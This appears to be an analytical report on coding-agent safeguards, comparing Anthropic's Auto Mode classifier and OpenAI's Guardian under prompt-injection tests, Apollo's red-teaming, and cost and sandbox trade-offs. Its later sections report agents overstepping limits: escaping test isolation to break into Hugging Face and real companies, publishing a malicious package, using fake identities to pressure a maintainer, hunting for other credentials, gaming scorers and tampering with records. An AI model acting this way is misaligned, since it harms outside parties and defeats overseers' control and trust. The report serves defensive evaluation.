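| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with Auto Mode | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with Auto Mode |
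|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.8** | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 and 1 |
| **Mythos 5** | 29.7% | 0% | 71 and 0 |
| **Opus 5** | 3.70% | 0% | 11 and 0 |
| **Sonnet 5** | 0.93% | 0% | 9 and 0 |

Roughly 400 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, but only one succeeded with Auto Mode. The checker clearly helps protect a model that these attacks often mislead.

Auto Mode in this test included both the classifier and the probe for planted instructions. Anthropic also tested the probe without the classifier in 40 coding scenarios, where it cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. The two tests differ too much to work out the classifier's share of the protection by subtracting one result from the other.

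These were also Anthropic's own tests, and the system card doesn't specify whether the attackers could practice against Auto Mode. An attacker who had only practiced against the model without Auto Mode would be less prepared for the checker.

### What zero in 720 can prove

A test with no successes can only rule out success rates high enough that at least one success would have been very likely, so the true rate may still be above zero.

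If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 720 is (1 − p)⁷²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.4%:

1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.4%

A true rate above 0.4% is therefore unlikely, under the assumption that every attempt was a fresh test. But Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios ten times. If a model recognizes a planted instruction on the first run, it will probably recognize it on the other nine as well. In the extreme case, all ten runs of a scenario have the same outcome, and the test contains only 72 independent results:

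1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 4%

The first calculation implies that up to 4 of 1,000 new attempts (0.4%) might succeed, and the second that up to 40 of 1,000 new scenarios (4%) might contain an attack that works. The right number is somewhere in between, probably nearer 4% for predicting the results of attacks that nobody has tried yet.

Other results in the system card support this. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 of them would succeed about 38% of the time:

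1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The measured figure was 20.0%. Some attacks or situations seem to produce repeated successes, and others hardly any. Ten more runs of a scenario therefore add much less information than ten new scenarios.

Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. On August 27, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Opus 5 in Auto Mode. Rehberger said it worked 80% of the time, apparently over a small number of runs. Willison later agreed that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, so it doesn't contradict the zero result, but it shows how much a set of 72 scenarios can leave out.

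Thariq Shihipar, one of the two Anthropic team members Willison had interviewed in July, wrote on Twitter that a better title for the August announcement would have been "defeating the lethal trifecta". This is Willison's name for an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. Willison replied that he would love to believe it. The test result is not enough to call the problem solved, because it is consistent with a 4% failure rate on similar attacks and shows nothing about other kinds.

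### Who designed the test, and for which model

Anthropic paid for the test and chose whether to publish it. But Trajectory Labs withheld the 72 scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic couldn't prepare its models or its checker for them.

The testers tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the models in the published results. This may still have favored the newer Claude models.

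For *Your AI agent can be compromised*, Gray Swan retried 2,679 successful attacks on 13 models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

If the same holds for the Trajectory Labs attacks, they would transfer more easily to GPT-5.6 Sol than to Claude models that are harder to mislead than Opus 4.7. A stricter test would tune the attacks against each product separately, with its checker on, as a determined attacker would. The Opus 5 system card warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

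Both products also used a browser tool that Trajectory Labs built. This kept conditions equal but left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. Anthropic therefore advises treating the results as a measure of the underlying model, not of all the protections a real user might have. The OpenAI model did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser.

The shared tool may have put Guardian at a particular disadvantage, because calls to a mislabeled tool can escape its review. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 42 successful attacks Guardian approved and how many it never reviewed. It also doesn't report how the 42 were spread across the 72 scenarios, so they could have come from as few as 5 scenarios or as many as 42.

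The comparison was already out of date when it appeared. Anthropic says in a footnote that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. The test used Codex 0.144.5, and by November 18 Codex had reached 0.170.0, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Claude Code has also changed a great deal since version 2.1.205, which Trajectory Labs used.

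### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the test, but it has published prompt-injection results of its own.

In April, Trębacz and colleagues reported that Guardian denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside site. Across all categories, which also included destructive deletions and data tampering, it denied 90.2%. They say Guardian allowed the rest mostly because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions.

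These catch rates are hard to reconcile with the Trajectory Labs result. If Guardian had stopped 99.3% of the 137 attacks that worked in Full Access mode, about 1 would still have succeeded. At 90.2%, about 13 would have, but 42 actually did.

The Trajectory Labs attacks may have been harder, and they included fraud and phishing, which OpenAI's categories don't obviously cover. Guardian may also never have reviewed some of the harmful actions.

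OpenAI updated its figures for the three GPT-5.6 models on August 3, four days before Anthropic's announcement. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in the content a model reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These figures are for the models and don't measure how well Guardian works.

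On the Gray Swan benchmark, the order was reversed. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, Terra 30.4% and Luna 43.9%. Luna was the safest of the three in the other company's test, so even a ranking of closely related models can depend on the choice of attacks.

*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later Anthropic system card, reports that newer models are even better at resisting planted instructions. As models get harder to mislead, tests like this one will reveal less about the checkers, unless testers deliberately include agents that follow the planted instructions.

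### Find, fix and retest

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and tested whether Auto Mode would block the harmful actions. The three sets of attacks covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Because the harmful actions were already in the records, the agent's own resistance couldn't hide a weakness in the classifier, as it may have in the Trajectory Labs test.

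Apollo then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, along with recommendations. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo retested it on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

Retesting only on the shared attacks could have been misleading. Suppose one of them sent a file to a particular website. Anthropic could raise the score on the shared set by blocking that website by name, without making the classifier any better at recognizing the same kind of leak to other addresses. A held-out set with different addresses would reveal this, because the block wouldn't raise the score there.

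The improved classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the earlier version had missed. It also missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Anthropic says the miss rate across the shared and held-out sets combined fell from 12% to 7%.

It is worth checking how these numbers fit together. Out of 1,000 attacks, a classifier with a 12% miss rate misses 120 and catches 880. If it then catches half of the 120 but loses 2% of the 880, the new number of misses is:

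60 + 18 = 78

That is 7.8%, a little more than the 7% Anthropic reports. The difference may only be rounding, or the classifier may have improved more on the attacks Anthropic had seen. In that case, the combined figure would make the classifier look slightly better than it is. The miss rate for the held-out set alone would settle the question, but Anthropic didn't publish it.

It also didn't publish the number of attacks, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. It didn't give a false-positive rate for the improved classifier either, so they can't tell whether the classifier simply blocks more of everything.

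Apollo's own post about the pilot, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), gives no miss rates. This post is separate from the October study of almost the same name. In it, Apollo writes that the pilot's purpose was to work out methods for this kind of test. Apollo also used fixed benchmarks, such as MonitoringBench, and a more interactive form of red-teaming.

Trębacz and colleagues had used the hard version of MonitoringBench for Guardian, which scored 96.1%. This could have allowed a direct comparison, but Anthropic hasn't published Auto Mode's score. The scoring rule is also generous, because Guardian gets credit for an attack if it would reject any of the agent's actions. Suppose an attack takes three harmful steps and a checker independently rejects each with a probability of 66%. It would then reject at least one of them 96% of the time:

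1 − 0.34³ ≈ 0.96

That may be enough if the checker rejects an early step, since the agent might stop there or a person might look into it. It is less useful if the checker rejects only the last step, after the data has left the computer.

### Why 7% isn't the everyday miss rate

Anthropic warns against applying the 7% figure to real use. Apollo built the attacks to find where the classifier fails, and Anthropic describes them as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

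The everyday miss rate isn't necessarily lower than the miss rate under attack. In Anthropic's March test on real overeager actions, with nobody trying to fool it, the classifier missed 17%, compared with 12% in Apollo's attacks before the improvements. The difference could be chance, since there were only 52 real cases. But overeager actions may be harder to judge, because the user may well have wanted a deletion, whereas hardly anyone wants their passwords sent to a stranger.

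The results also depend on the mix of actions tested, as they did in the test made of borderline cases. An ordinary week of programming may include many questionable deletions and no leaks.

### What Anthropic changed

Apollo identified four design problems through the pilot: when a checker should step in, what counts as the user's authorization, where data may go, and how much the checker should see. Anthropic's improvements address all four to some extent.

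Anthropic says the largest change was giving the classifier more information about the environment it protects. Before the agent pushes code or opens a pull request, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A `git push` that would be routine to the team's private repository can be a serious leak if it sends the same code to a public one. Previously, the classifier might have had only the command and the destination's name.

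Apollo warned that giving a checker more to read also takes more time and money and increases the risk of prompt injection. Facts such as whether a repository is public or holds uncommitted work add little injection risk, because they don't include text from a file or web page. If the classifier can't tell whether a repository is public, it judges the content being pushed by its other rules rather than blocking the push automatically.

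Anthropic also wrote more detailed rules on data, which distinguish secrets, such as passwords, from personal and confidential information and set out where each may go. For example, an agent asked to file a bug report about a failed payment might paste in a response from the payment system that includes a customer's email address. According to Anthropic's documentation from September, the classifier blocks this unless the user has named both that detail and the recipient, even if the repository is private.

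A similar rule covers inherently sensitive files, such as login keys, browser profiles and records of past conversations. The agent can't put their contents into a commit or a pull request unless the user has named both the source and the destination. These rules require more specific consent, which should reduce how often the classifier infers too much permission from a vague request. They will also block some actions that users thought they had clearly requested.

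For data exfiltration, Anthropic introduced a stricter rule, the hard deny, which blocks the action even if the user has agreed to it. This removes the main cause of the misses in March, when the classifier wrongly treated the user as having agreed. It can't help when the classifier fails to detect that an action sends data out.

A later rule addresses harmful changes that may do nothing until another program runs them, perhaps days afterwards. Since version 2.1.211, the classifier has blocked a commit or push on any branch if the change would send secrets or sensitive data outside the repository when it runs. It does this even if the commit or push would not itself trigger the code. This prevents harm that would otherwise happen where the classifier can't check it, but it requires judging what code might do later, which is harder than judging a command that is about to run.

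Apollo said on July 13 that Anthropic had implemented its recommendations, so the version in the Trajectory Labs test probably included many of these changes. Anthropic added the timing rule later. It also later added rules, in versions 2.1.257 and 2.1.261, on using the computer's own login details and on links that contain the shared data in their address. Anthropic hasn't published a new miss rate to show how much these later additions help.

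### What a miss rate under attack means for an ordinary user

A miss rate under attack measures how often the checker misses attacks that reach it. A user's risk also depends on how often attacks reach the checker, which varies widely between users.

Take a checker that misses 7% of attacks, and two people who each run 1,000 sessions a year. One works only on their own code, and the checker faces an attack in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. The other has an agent that reads bug reports from strangers all day, and the checker faces one in 1 of every 100. (These rates are invented.) The first person has about a 0.7% chance of at least one successful attack in a year. The second has about a 50% chance:

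1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.07)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

The second person would benefit far more from limiting either what the agent reads from strangers or what it can access than from switching to a checker that misses 5%.

The number of attempts also matters. In the 40 coding scenarios from the Opus 5 system card, only 0.56% of attempts against the model succeeded without safeguards, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 13 of them. With the probe switched on, the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to 4. The 13 in 40 figure is more relevant to someone facing a patient attacker. Anthropic argues that real attackers seldom have this advantage, because they don't know exactly how their target is set up and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

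But an attacker can target many people at once, rather than trying the same person repeatedly, by planting an instruction on a web page. If 100,000 agents read the page and the attack works on 0.1% of them, it succeeds 100 times. A success rate that seems negligible to one user can still make an attack worthwhile, and people will copy the attacks that work.

Attack tests are most useful for comparing versions of the same checker on the same unseen attacks. Apollo's retest did this, and its results are good evidence that Auto Mode improved over the summer. They are much weaker evidence that one company's product is better than another's, or that the checker would miss 7 in every 100 dangerous actions in real use.

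The same caution applies to the October result. How much it should worry an ordinary user depends largely on how often coding agents act against their users without being told to.

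## Do coding agents act against their users, or mostly make mistakes?

In most published cases, a coding agent misjudged what its user wanted or went too far in pursuing a task. No published incident clearly shows an agent working towards a hostile aim of its own. But during tests in 2026, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models broke into other organizations' computers. Some of OpenAI's agents had written in their reasoning that nobody had authorized this, so it is hard to call their actions a mistake.

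### Four causes of a dangerous action

In its March engineering post, Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, prompt injection, an honest mistake, and a misaligned model. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming a shared database is a test copy. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic attributes three incidents in its internal log to overeagerness. In one, the agent deleted the remote branches. In another, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. In the third, it tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, where a mistake can lose customers' data or take a service offline. Anthropic doesn't report whether the incidents caused any damage.

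In another case, the agent got a login error. It searched the computer's settings for other tokens that might work, rather than asking the user for access.

Overeagerness and honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to a misinterpreted instruction, which sounds like an honest mistake, but still counts it as overeager. The agent that tried to cancel the wrong job on a cluster may have thought the job was the user's, or may have known it was guessing. A checker doesn't have to determine which it was, because it should block the action either way.

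Auto Mode stopped three more actions inside Anthropic, according to the August announcement. Two were the attempt to publish an internal report and the over-broad cloud role for billing data. In the third, which could have done far more damage, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs running on a cluster. It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. Anthropic doesn't say what the user had asked for, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent misunderstood the request or overreached. In all three cases, the agent then found a safer way or checked with the user.

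*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a real attempt at prompt injection by an AI agent, which tried to plant malicious instructions where other people's AI tools might read and follow them. The institute found no resulting harm.

Anthropic gave no example of a misaligned model. It wrote in March that "we don't currently see this in practice" and that it tests every model it releases for misalignment.

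### Break-ins during tests

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. The agents got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

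OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

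The agents obtained login details and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The Decoder reports that credentials on four other platforms were also compromised. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive. It isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

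The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to three organizations' systems. The evaluation prompts instructed Claude to break into a fictional target and stated that Claude had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

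- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached several hundred rows of live data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and Claude used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems.
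- An internal research model broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The company now has monitors that can block an agent during a test, stricter requirements for outside testing partners, and pre-release tests for this behavior. It also paused some training and moved teams to security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

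UK AISI had its own incident in late July, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but said several cases came close to causing some. It is now restricting internet access, monitoring tests as they run, and checking that each task has a legitimate solution.

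In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken less serious unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. These happened during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### Overzealous or hostile?

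Anthropic initially called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model.) Claude was told to attack a target and was told, falsely, that it could not reach anything outside the exercise. It treated real companies as part of the exercise, arguably with good reason.

Anthropic has since revised that view. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real.

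Anthropic now describes the problem as recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Even the internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. But Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that any model had a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

The UK incident is stronger evidence of hostility. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, yet it invented people to pressure a stranger. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results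 in models from other companies.

The institute nevertheless concludes that the agent was trying to solve its assigned challenge, and that deception was a by-product. Some misconfigured prompts had led agents to think that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because they also did so in some runs where they had everything they needed.

OpenAI's agents also had tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Wijk and colleagues used AI models to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the program that scored the test. Many agents already had the required answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had cheated to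 get it. They were wrong, and could have had full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

That makes the attack look more like cheating on an exam than hostility towards Hugging Face. But the agents understood what they were doing. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and very few held back as a result. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with records of their own work, though in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

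Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. Of all the incidents, this comes closest to agents pursuing a goal of their own, since nobody had asked them to help the group. Even so, the group existed mainly to cheat on the assigned tests. OpenAI believes the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

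Overzealous pursuit of a task therefore explains all these incidents better than a hostile aim does, but that is only partly reassuring. Anthropic defines an overeager agent as one that is trying to help. An agent that knowingly exceeds its authority to get a better score isn't trying to help, but it isn't pursuing an independent goal either, so it falls somewhere between overeagerness and misalignment.

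Such an agent can also act against the people who started it. OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems and tried to cheat on its test. In everyday programming, the equivalent might be an agent that can't fix a bug and quietly changes the test that detects it.

### Milder cases in simulated work

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe less serious behavior of the same kind. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to join in price-fixing, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for login details.

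*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes a subtler case. A version of the model accidentally saw answers it wasn't supposed to use. It submitted the leaked value anyway, but gave it a wider margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspiciously precise. Anthropic didn't observe this in the final version, and was "fairly confident" that such behavior came from attempts to solve users' tasks by unwanted means, not from hidden goals.

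Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date and also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Both can be true, because a more capable model may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does.

### How often does it happen?

The published rates differ enormously because they come from very different situations:

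| What was counted | Result |
|---|---|
| **Serious break-ins found in Anthropic's training and evaluation records** | 7 runs in about 481 million |
| **Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions in the UK test** | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol runs with unsanctioned actions in the UK test** | 1 of 35 (3%) |
| **Severely harmful actions by Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulated replication** | Roughly 80% |
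| **The same replication with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1** | Roughly 30% |

The seven break-ins are about one in 69 million transcripts, but in most of those the agent had little opportunity to break in. Anthropic's first scan, for signs of internet access, passed only 9.2 million transcripts on for closer review, and the rate among those is about one in 1.3 million. The search looked for break-ins as serious as the known ones, so the count of seven leaves out smaller transgressions.

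The UK test and Anthropic's replication gave agents far more opportunity and reason to misbehave than they normally have. The agents were given a hacking task, few safeguards and, in many cases, no permitted way to succeed. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI found that, in one test, its model could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

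It is also unclear how much newer models have improved. In the replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on real systems, but Mythos 5 had given the same justification while attacking real ones. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test.

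None of these figures measures the rate for ordinary coding. The closest is Anthropic's comparison of flagged customer sessions. In Auto Mode, 2.4% of those sessions contained serious unrequested harm, but the comparison doesn't separate mistakes from knowing violations. When a user asks an agent to tidy up branches, a wrong guess about which to delete is probably a much greater danger than anything like the July attacks.

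### A checker tuned to mistakes

Anthropic tuned Auto Mode's classifier to catch overeager behavior and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. It argues that the defense works whatever the cause, since the checker can block an action without identifying the motive. This is right for a single action, since deleting a colleague's branch does the same damage whether the agent was careless or determined.

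The difference shows after the block. An agent that made a mistake will usually accept the correction, while a determined one may keep looking for another way to the same result. Suppose a checker misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Auto Mode did in March, and an agent makes up to three different attempts. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is:

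1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43

In practice, the errors won't be fully independent, and Auto Mode brings back the permission prompts after three blocks in a row. But a miss rate for single mistakes understates the risk from an agent that keeps trying.

A determined agent may also give convincing reasons for its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors on its three main incidents, letting them read the agents' reasoning. They missed the incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning convinced them that nothing was real. Auto Mode's March design guards against this by withholding the agent's explanations from the classifier. That protection matters more now than when Anthropic was mainly worried about honest but mistaken claims.

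Neither company had its coding checker running during the July attacks, but both have since tested theirs on records of the attacks. Anthropic says Auto Mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents. OpenAI says Auto-review would have flagged many of its agents' dangerous actions, but gives no number. These results are encouraging for products designed for everyday programming, but replaying records can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked. Measuring that requires a test with a live agent that keeps trying.

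Such tests are relevant even to users who never run a hacking exercise, because ordinary programming includes many tasks that an agent can't finish with the access it has. The agent that hit a login error, for example, looked for other tokens to get around it. The July attacks began in much the same way, but the agents were more capable and had far more time.

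## When is automated approval enough, and what does it cost?

Automated approval is enough when the worst action the checker might wrongly allow would be easy to undo. It isn't enough on its own when an agent can change a live database or send out customers' records. The checker adds some computation and a wait before many actions, but it lets the agent work for much longer without stopping.

### Longer runs and more pull requests

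Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review, and finds an acceptable way forward after more than half of denials. These figures don't show which product interrupts people less, because Anthropic measured working time across all Claude Code use, while OpenAI counted approval stops.

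In Auto Mode, Anthropic also nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. This would lengthen runs even without the checker, so it may explain part of Anthropic's gain. But the agent then has to guess more often what the user meant.

The time saved by longer runs depends on how quickly the user would have answered each time the agent stopped. Suppose an agent has six hours of work to do and stops every 4 minutes, or 90 times. If it runs nine times as long between stops, it stops only 10 times. Avoiding those 80 stops saves 20 minutes if the user takes 15 seconds to answer each one, but more than 13 hours if the user is away and takes ten minutes on average. (All these numbers except the factor of nine are invented.) Someone at the keyboard gains little, but an overnight job may be impossible without longer runs.

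Anthropic also reports that Auto Mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't describe the comparison group, and Auto Mode may not have caused the difference. The most active developers may have adopted it first, in which case they were already shipping more pull requests than their colleagues. Developers with good automated tests may also have been more willing to let an agent work unattended, and good tests speed up work in any mode.

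Comparing the same developers before and after they started using Auto Mode would remove some of these differences, but the models also improved over those months, which could account for some of the change. The best test would turn on Auto Mode for a randomly chosen half of a company's developers. Even then, the number of pull requests would be an imperfect measure of the benefit, because pull requests vary in size and quality and somebody has to review the additional ones.

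### Who pays for the checks

According to Anthropic's September documentation, each check sends an extra request to a model, and the action can't run until the answer arrives. Most of the overhead comes from shell commands and network requests. Claude Code can reuse a decision about a network address when a program connects to it repeatedly.

On August 7, Anthropic stopped charging customers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these checks. It planned to do the same for Enterprise, API and cloud customers within about a month, but according to the September documentation, the checks still counted towards their usage.

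Codex customers may pay for reviews too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says automatic review makes extra model calls and can add to a customer's usage. Customers who connect with an API key pay for the tokens Codex uses, according to *Codex Pricing*.

In the forum thread *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, one customer reported 12,092 Codex turns in a month, more of them from the reviewer than from the models the company had chosen. This is a single case, and the number of turns doesn't show how much the reviews cost, because a review may be much shorter than a programming turn. The reply suggested going back to manual approval or loosening the policies.

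It is better to follow OpenAI's advice and fix the sandbox boundary before loosening the reviewer. For example, if tests write to a folder outside the sandbox, every test run may need a review. Letting the agent edit that folder ends those requests, along with their cost and delay. A more lenient reviewer would still have to review every run.

Neither company has published the average delay per review, although OpenAI monitors it. If each check took two seconds, 300 checks would add ten minutes to a session. That could irritate someone waiting for a result, but reviewing 300 prompts themselves would take 25 minutes, even at only five seconds each.

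### When the checker is wrong

If a team's agents attempt 12 dangerous actions a year and the checker misses 17% of them, as Auto Mode did in Anthropic's March test, about two would get through. That is worth accepting to avoid answering thousands of prompts if the agents can only damage files that the team can restore in an hour, but not if either action could erase the only copy of the customer database.

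A better checker lets fewer mistakes through, while other protections limit the damage from each one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the second approach containment and describes Auto Mode as one layer of defense inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". OpenAI likewise advises customers to use Auto-review alongside good sandbox design, monitoring and their own policies.

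In February 2026, before Auto Mode came out, an exercise at Anthropic showed why a sandbox matters. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step that sent the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude completed this step in 24 of 25 repeat runs.

A checker that compares actions with the user's request would have had little basis for blocking the action, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the network and on readable files would have worked. Auto Mode has since gained a rule against sending out secrets, and user consent can't override it. To apply that rule, the classifier still has to recognize what the command does, while a sandbox can block the address without analyzing the command.

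Sandboxes have gaps as well. Someone outside Anthropic showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the connection because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's servers. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own login token. A sandbox that allows an address allows everything the agent can do there, so a team that opens its sandbox to a code-hosting site may also have allowed uploads to strangers' projects there. Auto Mode checks where a push is going, so it could catch a push to a stranger's project.

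Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do even when both the checker and the sandbox let an action through. With a read-only database login, an agent can look up an order but can't delete it. It could still leak what it reads, so it shouldn't have a login for data it doesn't need. The cloud version of Codex provides configured secrets during setup and removes them before the agent starts work.

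Backups can restore a deleted table, as long as the agent's login can't delete the backups too. They don't help with a leaked password, which the team has to replace. Version control partly serves as a backup for code, and OpenAI recommends letting Codex edit freely only in folders that have it. Codex also makes the project's `.git` folder read-only inside its default sandbox, which protects the saved history but not uncommitted work.

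A person can review the few changes that matter most. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its documentation advises using Auto Mode when the user trusts the general direction of a task, but not as a replacement for reviewing sensitive operations. People often approve dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones, so human review works best when approval prompts are rare.

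Tight boundaries can make agents less successful and more expensive to run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full administrator rights and then under a strict policy. The policy removed those rights, allowed only listed network addresses and made most of the file system read-only. Success rates fell by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%.

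For GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, 15.3 of the 18 points were lost when the researchers removed the agent's administrator rights, before they restricted files or network access. Seven tasks were impossible under the strict policy. The researchers also didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered them only when commands failed. A team that tells the agent about its restrictions and assigns tasks that can be done within them would probably see a smaller drop.

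### Rules that always deny or always ask

Deny and ask rules don't rely on the checker's judgment, but they depend on how the agent writes the command. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for commands beginning with `git push` misses `git -C shop push`, which pushes from a folder called `shop`. It suggests adding a hook, a small program that inspects the full command. Branch protection on the server is a stronger safeguard than either a rule or a hook.

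Many developers write their rules in the `CLAUDE.md` instruction file instead. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, found 870 passages about security in 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files. Only about 4% to 16% of them had a matching built-in control in Claude Code, depending on how close the match had to be. For example, a deny rule can enforce "Never run `npm publish`", but no built-in rule can enforce "Never commit secrets", because rules match commands and file paths, not the contents of a commit.

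The method found only about two thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files, so the percentages may not apply to the rules it missed. Still, the finding suggests that teams can turn the few exact prohibitions into deny rules and leave the others to the checker, since Auto Mode's classifier also reads `CLAUDE.md`.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a written rules file with an enforced gate, using four coding agents with their permission prompts switched off. Three of the agents also faced temptations, such as a forbidden route to data they needed. With the gate in place, these three attempted a forbidden action in 5 of 90 steps (3 without the rules file and 2 with it), and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 45 comparable runs without a gate, forbidden requests reached the test service 7 times.

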